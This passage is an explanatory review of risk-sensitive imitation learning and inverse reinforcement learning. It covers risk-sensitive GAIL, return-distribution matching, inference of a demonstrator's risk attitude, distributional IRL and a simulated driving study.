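Lacotte and colleagues justify the extra machinery with their theorem that CVaRs can differ 1/α times as much as occupancy measures. More exactly, suppose the ordinary occupancy measures of agent and demonstrator are at most δ apart in Wasserstein distance, and let Δ be the largest difference in CVaR at level α that this permits, over all environments, policies and cost functions that don't change faster than the situation and action do. Then

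Δ ≥ δ/α.

The proof first shows that if the agent's and demonstrator's distributions over whole runs are within δ of each other, so are their occupancy measures, because the total costs of two runs differ by no more than the runs themselves do. A 2013 theorem on risk measures shows that the difference in CVaR can reach δ/α between policies whose distributions over runs are within δ. Since these policies also have occupancy measures within δ, the difference can be at least that large between policies with similar occupancy measures.

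The theorem describes the worst case, not how often anything like it happens. The factor also depends strongly on α. Lacotte and colleagues' experiments used CVaR at 30%, where the factor is only about 3.3, so they did not test the method on the rare disasters for which the theorem gives the strongest reason to use it.

### What the experiments with risk-sensitive GAIL found

Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the agent, as in GAIL. In each round, the agent performs 100 runs, and the algorithm scores them and the demonstrations with the current classifier. It then estimates the threshold that separates the worst 30% from the rest. When it updates the classifier, it gives runs beyond the threshold a weight of 1 + λ/α and the others a weight of 1. With a tail weight λ of 0.5 and α = 0.3, a run in the tail counts about 2.7 times as much as one outside it.

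Lacotte and colleagues used four simulated tasks and added noise to them because the originals are deterministic. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a push to the left had a random strength one time in five. In Pendulum, where it swings a pendulum upright, the torque was sometimes stronger than intended. The demonstrators for these two tasks were programs trained to lower CVaR.

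The procedure was less natural for Hopper and Walker. The demonstrators learned the deterministic tasks without regard to risk. Lacotte and colleagues then divided each demonstrator's recorded behaviour into 15 clusters and multiplied the costs by random factors that were largest where the demonstrator had rarely been. This made the demonstrator look risk-averse after the fact. An agent could also do well on these tasks by staying close to where the demonstrator went, which ordinary imitation already encourages.

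Lacotte and colleagues gave each agent 100 demonstrations, four times as many as Santara and colleagues used for Hopper and Walker, because only runs in the tail provide information about the tail. They trained every method with 10 random seeds and evaluated each of the last 100 policies from every training run on 300 new runs. The scores below, where lower is better, are the average cost plus the tail weight times CVaR at 30%, with 95% confidence intervals.

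| Task | Tail weight | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.5 | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | 0.05 | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker | 0.05 | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

On CartPole, the methods ranked clearly, with risk-sensitive GAIL first, RAIL second and GAIL last. They ranked the same on CVaR alone, with values of −208, −163 and −109. The demonstrator's CVaR was −294, which is 86 lower than risk-sensitive GAIL's, although their average costs were within 14 of each other. The risk-sensitive GAIL agent had therefore learned much less of the demonstrator's reliability than of her average performance.

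On Pendulum, none of the methods came close to the demonstrator. Risk-sensitive GAIL was no better than GAIL within the margin of error, and RAIL was worse than both. Lacotte and colleagues think more training and tuning would help. Because the agents had not learned to do the task properly, the results provide little evidence about how well the methods match a risk profile.

On Hopper, risk-sensitive GAIL and RAIL are indistinguishable. The tail weight of 0.05 may be part of the reason. At that weight, a run in the tail counts only about 1.2 times as much as any other run, so the training is nearly the same as GAIL's and the score is nearly the average cost. On Walker, the two methods are also within each other's margins.

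Lacotte and colleagues also report results for the best 10 of the last 100 policies. On Walker, risk-sensitive GAIL is clearly ahead of RAIL, at −7,953 against −7,714, and its CVaR of −6,451 nearly matches the demonstrator's −6,440. On Hopper, the two remain level, at −6,325 and −6,340. On Pendulum, risk-sensitive GAIL improves to 1,023, still far from 362. These results are harder to interpret because picking the best 10 policies requires the true costs, which an imitating agent does not have, and because the 10 policies differ from one measure to the next. On CartPole, selecting policies this way even reverses the order of GAIL and RAIL, which score −451 and −434.

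Lacotte and colleagues tested the version based on the Wasserstein distance only on CartPole. It scored −312 against −290 for GAIL with the same distance, and both did much worse than the standard versions. They suspect their neural networks were too small for the Wasserstein version but did not test this.

The evidence that risk-sensitive GAIL matches risk better than RAIL comes mostly from one task, balancing a pole on a cart. "Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" leaves for later work an agent that could adjust its risk relative to the demonstrator's, for instance by being more risk-averse.

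### Matching the whole return distribution

Matching a single CVaR leaves most of the distribution unconstrained, and a memoryless agent cannot copy a demonstrator who reacts to how the run has gone. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues make a similar criticism of imitation learning in general. They argue that standard methods assume demonstrators maximise expected return and follow memoryless policies, and that neither assumption fits experimental findings about people.

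Lazzati and Metelli drop both restrictions. Their objective, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is

minimise over all policies, with or without memory: W(η, η_dem)

where η is the agent's return distribution, η_dem is the demonstrator's, and W is the Wasserstein distance. If the agent gets this distance down to ε, its average return is within ε of the demonstrator's and its CVaR at every level α is within ε/α. Nobody has to choose α beforehand. The division by α remains, however. A distance of 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.2 in CVaR at 5%, and a difference of 1 at the 1% level, so matching the whole distribution fairly well is no guarantee about its far end.

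The number of demonstrations the agent needs depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Total variation, another common distance, treats outcomes of 5 and 5.0001 as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task in which every run has a slightly different total reward, so learning the distribution in total variation requires learning the probability of each run. With 11 situations and five steps, even 9,999 demonstrations would leave any algorithm with an expected error of at least 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance gives almost no weight to such tiny differences, which is appropriate when the total reward is what matters.

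### A policy that remembers its running total

Searching through all policies with memory is infeasible except in tiny tasks, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. Lazzati and Metelli show that the agent needs to remember only one number, the reward it has collected so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, traces this idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who used it to find the policy with the best CVaR.

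An agent can match the demonstrator's return distribution exactly by taking each action as often as she did in the same situation, at the same step and with the same running total. Her choices may also have depended on other parts of the history, but the agent can average over those without changing the return distribution. If the agent and demonstrator reach each combination of situation and running total equally often at one step, and choose actions with the same frequencies there, they also reach each combination equally often at the next step. This continues to the end of the run, where the running total is the return. The agent is therefore matching an ordinary occupancy measure in an enlarged task whose situations include the running total.

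There may still be too many totals. With 10 situations, five actions and 10 steps, nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ histories lead up to the last step, and each could have its own total. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the reward at each step to the nearest multiple of a number θ. With θ at 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, five steps allow at most 101 totals. The rounding adds an error of at most θ times the number of steps, or 0.25 in this example, but the error is usually much smaller.

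They offer two algorithms. RS-BC, for risk-sensitive behavioural cloning, uses only the demonstrations and the known rewards:

- Round the rewards and compute the running total at every step of every demonstration.
- For each step, situation and running total, count how often the demonstrator took each action.
- Take actions with those frequencies, or at random where the demonstrations contain no example.

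Suppose the demonstrator collects a second reward only if her first was 0. Plain cloning learns to take the second reward half the time. RS-BC learns to take it always when the total reward so far is 0 and never when it is 1, so it copies her exactly.

RS-KT, the version for known transitions, also needs the probability with which each action leads to each next situation:

- Compute the total reward of each demonstration, which gives an estimate of the demonstrator's return distribution.
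- Among all policies that remember their running total, find the one whose return distribution is closest to this estimate. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.
- Read the action probabilities off the solution.

RS-KT uses the demonstrator's actions only to add up her rewards, so any behaviour with the same distribution of totals counts as equally good. The agent may therefore get her results by acting entirely differently, and it does not learn what she did or avoided for reasons that the reward leaves out.

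### How many demonstrations the algorithms need

Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, ε the permitted Wasserstein distance and δ the permitted probability of failure. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the following numbers of demonstrations are enough, apart from constants and, for RS-BC, logarithmic factors:

- RS-BC: S × H⁶ × ln(1/δ) × (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³
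- RS-KT: H² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

To halve the error, RS-BC may thus need eight times as many demonstrations and RS-KT four times as many. The best known bound for matching only the average return grows with H³ and 1/ε², so by these bounds RS-BC needs considerably more demonstrations to match the whole distribution. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and Metelli do not know whether they are tight.

RS-KT's bound does not depend on S or A, the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm only has to estimate the distribution of one number, the demonstrator's return, and this is no harder when the task has more states. It gets everything else from its knowledge of the environment.

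### Results on small random tasks

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, in which plain cloning could not match demonstrators with memory, also tested RS-BC, RS-KT and MIMIC-MD. MIMIC-MD is given the transition probabilities but produces a memoryless policy. The random tasks had two situations, two actions and five steps. For demonstrators with memory, each method's average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's return distribution was as follows.

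| Demonstrations | 20 | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Plain cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The two memoryless methods stop improving at an error of about 0.07, while RS-BC and RS-KT keep improving. RS-BC's error is only slightly lower than plain cloning's with 20 demonstrations, but it is less than a tenth of cloning's with 10,000. When the demonstrator is memoryless, cloning does better because it doesn't have to learn separate frequencies for running totals that make no difference. Its advantage over RS-BC is small, however. With 10,000 demonstrations, cloning's error is 0.003, compared with 0.004 for RS-BC and 0.010 for RS-KT. An engineer who is unsure whether a demonstrator has memory therefore loses little accuracy by assuming so, at least with plenty of data.

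The rounding affects RS-KT more than RS-BC. When Lazzati and Metelli increased θ from 0.05 to 0.5, RS-BC's final error rose to 0.022, still well below cloning's, but RS-KT's rose to 0.106, worse than cloning's. RS-KT is designed to match a distribution of rounded totals, and it can do that without matching the true distribution, whereas RS-BC still copies the demonstrator's actions.

The comparison reverses in larger tasks. With 300 situations and five actions, RS-BC's error was 0.169 with 20 demonstrations and still 0.166 with 10,000. This is probably because there are about 61,000 combinations of step, situation and running total, more than the 50,000 decisions in the demonstrations, so RS-BC often has no example to follow. RS-KT first estimates the demonstrator's return distribution, and the error of that estimate fell from 0.169 to 0.008. The full algorithm's error can be at most twice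 that, but Lazzati and Metelli did not run it on these tasks because the linear program would have taken too long.

### Known and unknown rewards

Both algorithms assume that the agent knows the demonstrator's reward. Imitation is still useful, even though such an agent could simply maximise the reward, because the reward doesn't settle how much risk to take for it. Finance is one example, and Lazzati and Metelli (2026) open with it in *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, the version they gave at a workshop on financial AI. Everyone can see how much money an investment made, but a program would have to learn from an investor's record which gains she gave up to avoid which losses.

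Most imitation problems aren't like this. Nobody has a formula for the cost of a crash relative to a late arrival, and the usual reason for demonstrating a task is that nobody can write its reward down. For this case Lazzati and Metelli propose to match the return distribution under every possible reward function at once:

minimise over policies, maximise over reward functions r: W(η under r, η_dem under r)

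They prove that about S × A × H³ × ln(1/δ) / ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution under all reward functions at once. Copying an arbitrary demonstrator's distribution over entire runs, by contrast, can take exponentially many. With that estimate and known transition probabilities, a policy that solves the resulting optimisation problem would have a return distribution within 2ε of the demonstrator's under every reward function.

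Nobody has an efficient way to solve it, though. Each reward function has its own running total, so remembering a single total is no longer enough, and the agent may have to remember much more. When the reward is unknown, the difficulty is now the computation rather than the number of demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli do extend their algorithms to intermediate cases, in which the reward is one of a few candidates or a weighted sum of known features.

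Even when the rewards are known, the results cover only tasks small enough for a table with one entry per situation, which rules out even a driving simulator with continuous speeds and distances. The simulations also use random artificial demonstrators, not recordings of people, so they don't show how strongly a person's past results influence her choices or how much a memoryless copy of her would get wrong.

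Later work addresses related problems. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses entire return distributions to infer rewards. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare how often the agent and the demonstrator move from one situation to another. This is also a form of occupancy matching, so it can miss differences in risk for the same reason as GAIL.

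*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes an experiment on a problem for all the matching methods: what to do if the demonstration was lucky. The demonstrator takes a risky action twice and a safe one from then on, and in the recorded run it never enters a state it cannot leave. The agent can follow the demonstrator everywhere and risk getting trapped, or imitate it only in the less dangerous states. An agent that matches return distributions does not have this choice if it has only this run. One run gives one return, with no spread, so RS-KT would treat the lucky return as the demonstrator's whole distribution and look for a policy that achieves it every time.

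## Inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk

To weigh risks as its demonstrator does, an agent has to infer her attitude to risk from her choices. Suppose she chooses Safe, which always costs 10, over Risky, which costs 5 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise. Risky has the lower average cost, so she may be cautious. A tail weight of at least 0.12 on CVaR at 20% would explain her choice. She may instead be risk-neutral but mind the bad outcome more than the agent thinks, which would explain her choice if that outcome costs her at least 55. Or she may be risk-neutral and mistakenly believe that the bad outcome happens at least one time in seven.

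The agent should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If the demonstrator overestimated the chance of the bad outcome, and the agent knows it is one in ten, then an agent with her attitude to risk should choose Risky. If she was cautious, or if the bad outcome is a loss of 55 to her, it should choose Safe. One choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so every method of inferring a risk attitude has to assume something about the demonstrator.

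### Known costs and an unknown risk measure

Majumdar, Singh, Mandlekar and Pavone presented the first version of one such method at a 2017 robotics conference, and Singh and colleagues extended it. They assume that the demonstrator uses a coherent risk measure, and they call the set of probabilities over which she takes the worst average cost her risk envelope. If the agent knows the costs, finding her attitude means finding the envelope. The algorithm starts with every possible assignment of probabilities and removes some of them after each choice:

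- Find the probabilities under which the observed action would have been the best one on average.
- Among these, use a linear program to find the probabilities that give the action its highest average cost.
- Remove all probabilities that would give the action a higher average cost than that.

The last step is valid because the demonstrator chose the action with the lowest worst-case average cost. Singh and colleagues show that this worst case can't exceed the cost found in the second step, so no distribution in her envelope can give a higher average cost than that.

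Suppose a driver chooses a gap u behind another car. Her penalty is u² if the car ahead keeps going and (10 − u)² if it brakes, because a gap of 10 would then have been ideal. When the probability of braking is q, the average penalty is lowest at u = 10q. The driver keeps a gap of 3, which is the best choice only if q is 30%, and her average penalty is then 21. A higher q would raise that average above 21, so the algorithm removes every probability of braking above 30%.

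If the leader really brakes 10% of the time, the driver is acting as if it braked 30% of the time. She may believe the probability is 30%, or she may consider anything from 10% to 30% possible and prepare for the worst. More choices of the same kind won't show which, but a second task can if it adds a fine of 100 whenever the leader carries on, whatever the gap. A driver who believes the probability is 30% ignores the fine, since she can't influence it, and still keeps a gap of 3. For a driver who prepares for the worst, carrying on is now the bad outcome, so she assumes the lowest probability of braking, 10%, and keeps a gap of 1. The algorithm can then remove everything below 10% as well. Ellsberg's urns separate caution from belief in the same way, by changing which colour wins.

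Singh and colleagues prove that the agent eventually predicts the demonstrator's choices exactly, given infinitely many choices that cover a whole region of situations. The proof requires that she always choose optimally and that the costs be strictly convex in the action, as the squares above are. The result does not guarantee that the recovered envelope matches hers. In a simulated test with three possible outcomes, about 20 choices brought the recovered envelope close to the true one, but the simulated demonstrator followed the model perfectly, which a person would not.

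Until the agent has seen enough of the demonstrator's choices, its envelope is too large, so it prepares for worse cases than she does. In the driving example, an agent with no data would keep a gap of 5, where both outcomes are equally bad. If the aim is to avoid crashes, it is better for the agent to be too cautious than not cautious enough.

### Known rewards and an unknown utility function

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead describe the demonstrator's attitude with a utility function. This changes the weight of outcomes, whereas a coherent risk measure changes the weight of probabilities. They assume that the demonstrator maximises the average of U(total reward), where U measures how much each total is worth to her. She is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if it flattens as the total grows, and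 risk-seeking if it steepens.

Utility functions and coherent risk measures can't always represent the same preferences. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, someone can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would take the gamble if they had already won €1,000, but not if they had won nothing. A utility function can express this, but a coherent risk measure applied to the remaining choice can't, because by translation invariance the €1,000 improves both options equally. No utility function, however, explains people's choices between Ellsberg's urns. Singh and colleagues also cite Rabin's calibration theorem, under which even slight aversion to moderate losses in a utility model implies implausibly strong aversion to large ones. An agent that uses either model will therefore misjudge some people's attitudes to risk.

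Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, depending on the situation, the step and the amount already won. Ten gave answers that varied with the amount won. This is some evidence that how much risk people take depends on how a run has gone, which memoryless models rule out. But the sample was small, the participants described choices instead of making them, and mentioning the amount won may have prompted them to consider it.

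Even when the agent knows the rewards, many utility functions fit the same behaviour. In the choice between Safe and Risky, let D(c) be how bad a cost of c is for the demonstrator, on a scale where D(0) = 0 and D(40) = 40. Choosing Safe shows only that

D(10) ≤ 0.9 × D(5) + 0.1 × 40.

One solution is D(5) = 5 and D(10) = 8, and another is D(5) = 1 and D(10) = 2. If the chance of the bad outcome falls to 5%, the first solution gives Risky a score of 6.75 and Safe a score of 8, so she should switch to Risky. The second gives Risky 2.95 and Safe 2, so she should stay with Safe. An agent that has seen only her original choice can't predict which option she will choose now.

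Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of ambiguity can undermine three uses of an inferred utility. Two utilities that fit the demonstrations equally well can imply entirely different best policies when the probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original task, a policy that is nearly optimal under one can be much worse under the other, so the agent may fail to imitate the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The two utilities can also assign different values to the same policy. The proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

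Demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. If the agent knew all the demonstrator's best deterministic policies for every possible combination of rewards and transition probabilities, only one utility function would fit, provided that the task has at least three situations, two actions and two steps. Nobody will collect such data, but the agent can learn a lot from a few well-chosen tasks. For example, the demonstrator could choose between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble that loses either nothing or 40. If she switches from the gamble to the certain loss when the chance of losing 40 reaches 12%, then D(10) is 12% of 40, or 4.8. Repeating the choice with a certain loss of 5 gives D(5).

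Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms, both based on how much better than the demonstrator a policy could do if a candidate utility were hers. If the answer is "no better", her behaviour is optimal under that utility and the candidate fits. CATY-UL adds up these gaps over all environments and accepts a candidate if the total is below a threshold. TRACTOR-UL searches for a candidate that fits:

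- Compute the best policy for the current candidate.
- Compare the policy's return distribution with the demonstrator's.
- Lower the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often than she does, and raise the utility of totals that she reaches more often.
- Repeat with the new candidate.

TRACTOR-UL worked fastest with very large steps on the lab members' answers. Lazzati and Metelli think this is partly because so many utilities fit one person's behaviour in one environment that a precise search is unnecessary. In simulations with several environments, much smaller steps were sometimes best, which they explain by saying that fewer utilities fit.

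### A fixed attitude and an unknown reward

An agent can also assume the demonstrator's attitude to risk and infer the reward, but that assumption alone doesn't make the inferred reward unique. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, following van der Laan and colleagues, that the reward becomes unique if the agent also knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, if a parked car neither gains nor loses anything wherever it stands, the agent can measure every other action against parking. Someone has to tell the agent this, because the demonstrations don't contain it.

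In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Wu, Zhao and Wu drop another common assumption, that an action's reward is fixed in a given situation. A robot that grips a fragile object the same way twice may get different results, so they treat the reward as random and infer its distribution for each situation and action.

They also distinguish between matching two return distributions and ordering them. The Wasserstein distance between Safe and Risky is 7.5, whichever of them the demonstrator chose. A distance measures how far the agent's returns are from hers, but it leaves out the basic assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that she did better than the alternatives by her own standards. To express that assumption, Wu, Zhao and Wu use first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of rewards dominates another if,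 for every threshold, it gives no greater probability of a reward at or below that threshold. Equivalently, anyone who prefers more reward to less, whatever their utility function, likes the first distribution at least as much as the second.

Their measure of how far the demonstrator is from dominating the agent is

the integral over z of max(F_dem(z) − F_agent(z), 0),

where F(z) is the probability of a total reward of z or less. If she chose Safe and the agent chooses Risky, the result is 4.5: in nine runs out of ten, Risky does better by 5. If the roles are reversed, it is 3, because in one run out of ten Safe does better by 30. The two figures add up to the Wasserstein distance of 7.5. Neither option dominates the other, which is why someone's choice between them can reveal an attitude to risk at all.

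The algorithm adjusts the inferred rewards to reduce this measure. In the example, it could reduce the measure to zero by making Risky's good outcome no better than Safe. But then everyone would choose Safe, cautious or not, so the inferred rewards would explain the demonstrator's choice without any reference to caution. A penalty for departing from a prior guess about the rewards may prevent the algorithm from going that far.

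Ideally, the agent's policy would then concentrate on the parts of the distribution where dominance fails. Since these can't be observed during training, Wu, Zhao and Wu train the policy with a risk measure chosen in advance (CVaR at 5% in the main experiments). This choice affects what the agent infers. In one test, a simulated risk-averse demonstrator moves around a small grid with two rewarding squares and, in nine runs out of ten, goes to the one whose reward is reliable. From these ten runs, the method infers that the other square's reward is variable. But the agent sees no rewards, so the demonstrator's avoidance of that square is evidence of variability only if the demonstrator dislikes variability. A lower average reward would explain the same choices just as well if the demonstrator were risk-neutral.

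The larger experiments used simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit, and Hopper and Walker faced similar random penalties for leaning too far. The demonstrators were programs trained to improve CVaR, and the agents learned from ten runs. The scores are average returns, so higher is better.

| | Demonstrator | Distributional method | Plain cloning |
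|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 ± 44 | 3,469 ± 59 | 2,828 ± 281 |
| Hopper | 892 ± 3 | 886 ± 1 | 346 ± 1 |
| Walker | 1,478 ± 200 | 1,526 ± 148 | 1,321 ± 26 |

The method came close to the demonstrators on all three tasks, but Wu, Zhao and Wu knew that the demonstrators were risk-averse. They also tested what happens on HalfCheetah when the agent assumes a different attitude to risk.

| Risk measure chosen for training | Average return |
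|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 3,540 ± 44 |
| CVaR at 50% | 3,384 ± 151 |
| CVaR at 90%, close to risk-neutral | 2,851 ± 690 |
| Moderately risk-seeking | 1,755 ± 13 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | 445 ± 2 |

The score for CVaR at 5% is higher here than in the main results, where the demonstrator scores 3,540, so small differences at the top of the table mean little. The larger differences suggest that a rough idea of the demonstrator's attitude to risk is enough, but that an agent can fail badly if it mistakes a cautious demonstrator for a risk-seeking one. With human demonstrators, nobody knows the right risk measure beforehand. Wu, Zhao and Wu leave learning it from demonstrations to future work and do not claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

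In one case, they could compare their inferred rewards with an independent measurement. The average rewards they inferred from 159 recordings of freely moving mice had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine levels measured in the animals' brains. The correlation is modest, but few studies of inferred rewards can check them against anything other than the behaviour itself.

### Inferring both costs and attitude

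Singh and colleagues also try to infer the costs and the risk measure together. They model the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The demonstrator's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by weights, which makes the two hard to separate. For example, a 10% chance of losing 40 has the same average loss as a 20% chance of losing 20. They therefore treat each product of a probability and a weight as one unknown and remove the products that are inconsistent with her choices, as before.

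The agent can then split the products into probabilities and weights. Adding up the products over all outcomes gives the weight of each feature, and adding them up over all features gives the probability of each outcome. With three outcomes and three features there are nine products, but two probabilities and two weights determine all of them. The linear program does not enforce this pattern, so the split is only approximate, but it is probably about right if the products fit the pattern closely. In a simulation with 200 choices, the inferred weights were all close to the true ones.

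For decisions that unfold over time this approach becomes intractable. A driver plans what to do if the leader brakes and what to do if it accelerates, but a recording shows only her response to what the leader actually did. Singh and colleagues therefore give up the guarantees and use maximum likelihood, which looks for the costs and attitude that make her recorded actions most probable. They assume that

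the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × its risk),

where β is a positive number and the risk is the demonstrator's own worst-case assessment, looking two manoeuvres ahead. The lower the risk, the more likely she is to take the action, but mistakes are possible. To keep the computation manageable, they let her choose among 15 sequences of steering and acceleration for the first manoeuvre and five for the second. They describe her attitude by an upper and a lower limit on the probability that she gives to each manoeuvre.

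### What the driving study found

Singh and colleagues tested this method on the ten people who followed an erratic driver in a simulator. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes, with a probability of 10%. The participants knew which manoeuvres were possible, when they would happen and that their own driving didn't affect them, but not how likely each one was. Each participant took about a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions. The leading car made the same sequence of manoeuvres for everyone.

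Singh and colleagues compared the risk-sensitive model with a standard one, which assumes that the driver is risk-neutral and knows the true probabilities. Both models used the same six features, which penalised driving too close, falling too far behind, moving at a different speed from the leader, jerky acceleration, being out of line with the leader and leaving the road. The table shows how much smaller the risk-sensitive model's prediction errors were for three participants they discuss in detail, and on average for all ten.

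| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, about six car lengths behind | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 5, often braked early | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 4, about three car lengths behind | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% |
| Average of all ten | 10.6% | 11.4% | 11.0% |

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, and improved most for those it classified as averse to risk or to unknown odds. When participant 2 came dangerously close to the leader, within four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 89%. The risk-neutral model's predictions varied widely, and some had the cars moving even closer together. The risk-sensitive model did worse in a few segments, mostly by predicting too much caution when the cars were five or six lengths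 apart and there was little risk. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and expect more training data to help.

The sideways errors make it unclear how much of the improvement is due to modelling risk. Singh and colleagues explain that the danger came mainly from the leader's braking and accelerating, so both models should predict sideways movement about equally well. Yet the average improvement was as large sideways as in distance, and predictions for participant 4, whom they classify as risk-neutral, improved by 12%. The sideways errors were small to begin with, between 19 and 42 centimetres, so even a small reduction is a large percentage. But the risk-sensitive model also has more parameters to fit, which may partly explain why it does better.

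The model may also have captured a belief about the leader rather than an attitude to risk. For participant 2, it inferred probabilities of braking between about 50% and 85%, when the true figure was 30%. CVaR could not produce this range, because the probabilities it considers always include the true ones. Suppose this driver lost 10 whenever the leader did not brake. The true average loss would be 7, but the driver's worst-case average would be 5, so a driver who seems very cautious about braking would take this gamble more readily than a risk-neutral one. A belief that the leader brakes more often than it does seems a more natural explanation, at least in part. The driver also had little opportunity to learn the true frequency, since a minute contains only 40 manoeuvres, about 12 of them braking.

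Singh and colleagues argue that different costs alone can't explain the participants' behaviour. For participant 2, the two models had similar weights for the features that mattered most, but the risk-sensitive one predicted much better. For participant 5, the inferred costs depended on the model's assumption about risk. The weight on falling too far behind was 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 in the risk-neutral one. The comparison also rules out only different weights on these six features. None of them gives a crash a large cost of its own, so the comparison didn't include a risk-neutral driver who dreads crashes. It also didn't include a risk-neutral driver with mistaken beliefs, who would have been the best comparison for participant 2.

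The study therefore shows that distorting the probabilities improves predictions of how people drive. This helps a car anticipate other drivers, whatever causes the distortion. But imitating one of these people in a new situation also requires knowing the cause.

### Separating caution, cost and belief

Three people could choose Safe for different reasons. The first has a tail weight of 1/3 on CVaR at 20%. The second is risk-neutral, but the bad outcome costs her 75 instead of 40. The third is risk-neutral but believes the bad outcome is twice as likely as it really is. The table shows the highest certain cost each would accept to avoid a gamble between a cost of 5 and the bad outcome.

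| Chance of the bad outcome | Cautious | Higher cost | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 10%, with the odds stated | 12 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 26.9 | 40 | 40 |
| Certain, and she knows it | 40 | 75 | 40 |

At any chance up to 20%, the three people would accept the same certain cost of 5 plus 70 times the chance. An agent could watch thousands of such choices, with different chances and prices for safety, and still not know which person it was watching. More data would help only if it included other kinds of choice.

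Telling the demonstrator the odds, for instance by having her roll a die, removes the effect of a mistaken belief about them, provided that she accepts them. Only the third person would then switch from Safe to Risky. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility function makes no difference when every action has a certain result, so the agent can use such choices to learn how much she minds each outcome, whatever her attitude to risk. It can then infer that attitude from choices with stated odds, and finally her beliefs from choices with unknown odds.

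This order is easier to follow with money than with driving. Nobody can ask a driver to demonstrate how she would act if a crash were certain, and ordinary driving contains hardly any decisions with a 50% chance of disaster. Most recordings therefore lack the choices that would distinguish a driver's caution about risk from how bad she thinks a crash would be. A researcher could ask hypothetical questions instead, but people may not drive the way they say they would.

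An agent that can ask questions can choose informative ones. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how well an agent can infer a decision-maker's risk measure from repeated choices when the decision-maker often errs. The agent keeps a list of candidate measures and updates the probability of each one after every round. Even when the decision-maker picked the better option only 60% of the time, the agent roughly identified the right measure after about 100 rounds.

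The agent learns faster when more of the questions divide the candidates. Suppose two candidates disagree about every question, and 60 out of 100 answers agree with the first. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a surplus of 20 answers makes the odds about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the first candidate. If the candidates disagree about only 25 of the questions, and those answers split 15 to 10, the odds are less than 8 to 1. If they never disagree, as with the three people at chances up to 20%, the answers can't show the agent which candidate is right.

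The demonstrator's true risk measure may also be missing from the agent's list of candidates. In one of the tests, the true measure was a combination of 30% CVaR at 20%, 50% CVaR at 10% and 20% VaR at 20%. The closest candidate used a level of 30% in place of both 20% levels, and the algorithm became almost certain of it. That answer was nearly right, but the algorithm was certain only because the other candidates fitted worse. An agent therefore shouldn't treat its confidence in an inferred attitude as evidence that its model of the person is correct.

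All of these methods assume that the demonstrator usually chooses what is best by her own standards. Without that assumption, an agent can't infer her attitude to risk even when the odds are stated or the outcomes are certain. A driver who chooses Safe may want low costs and choose well, or want high costs and choose badly, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every task. The first seems more natural but is hardly simpler, since the second only swaps "low" for "high" and "well" for "badly". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the general point. People make systematic mistakes about risk, so somebody has to decide which of a person's choices count as mistakes before an agent can infer her attitude from her behaviour.

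## What it means to be safer than the demonstrations

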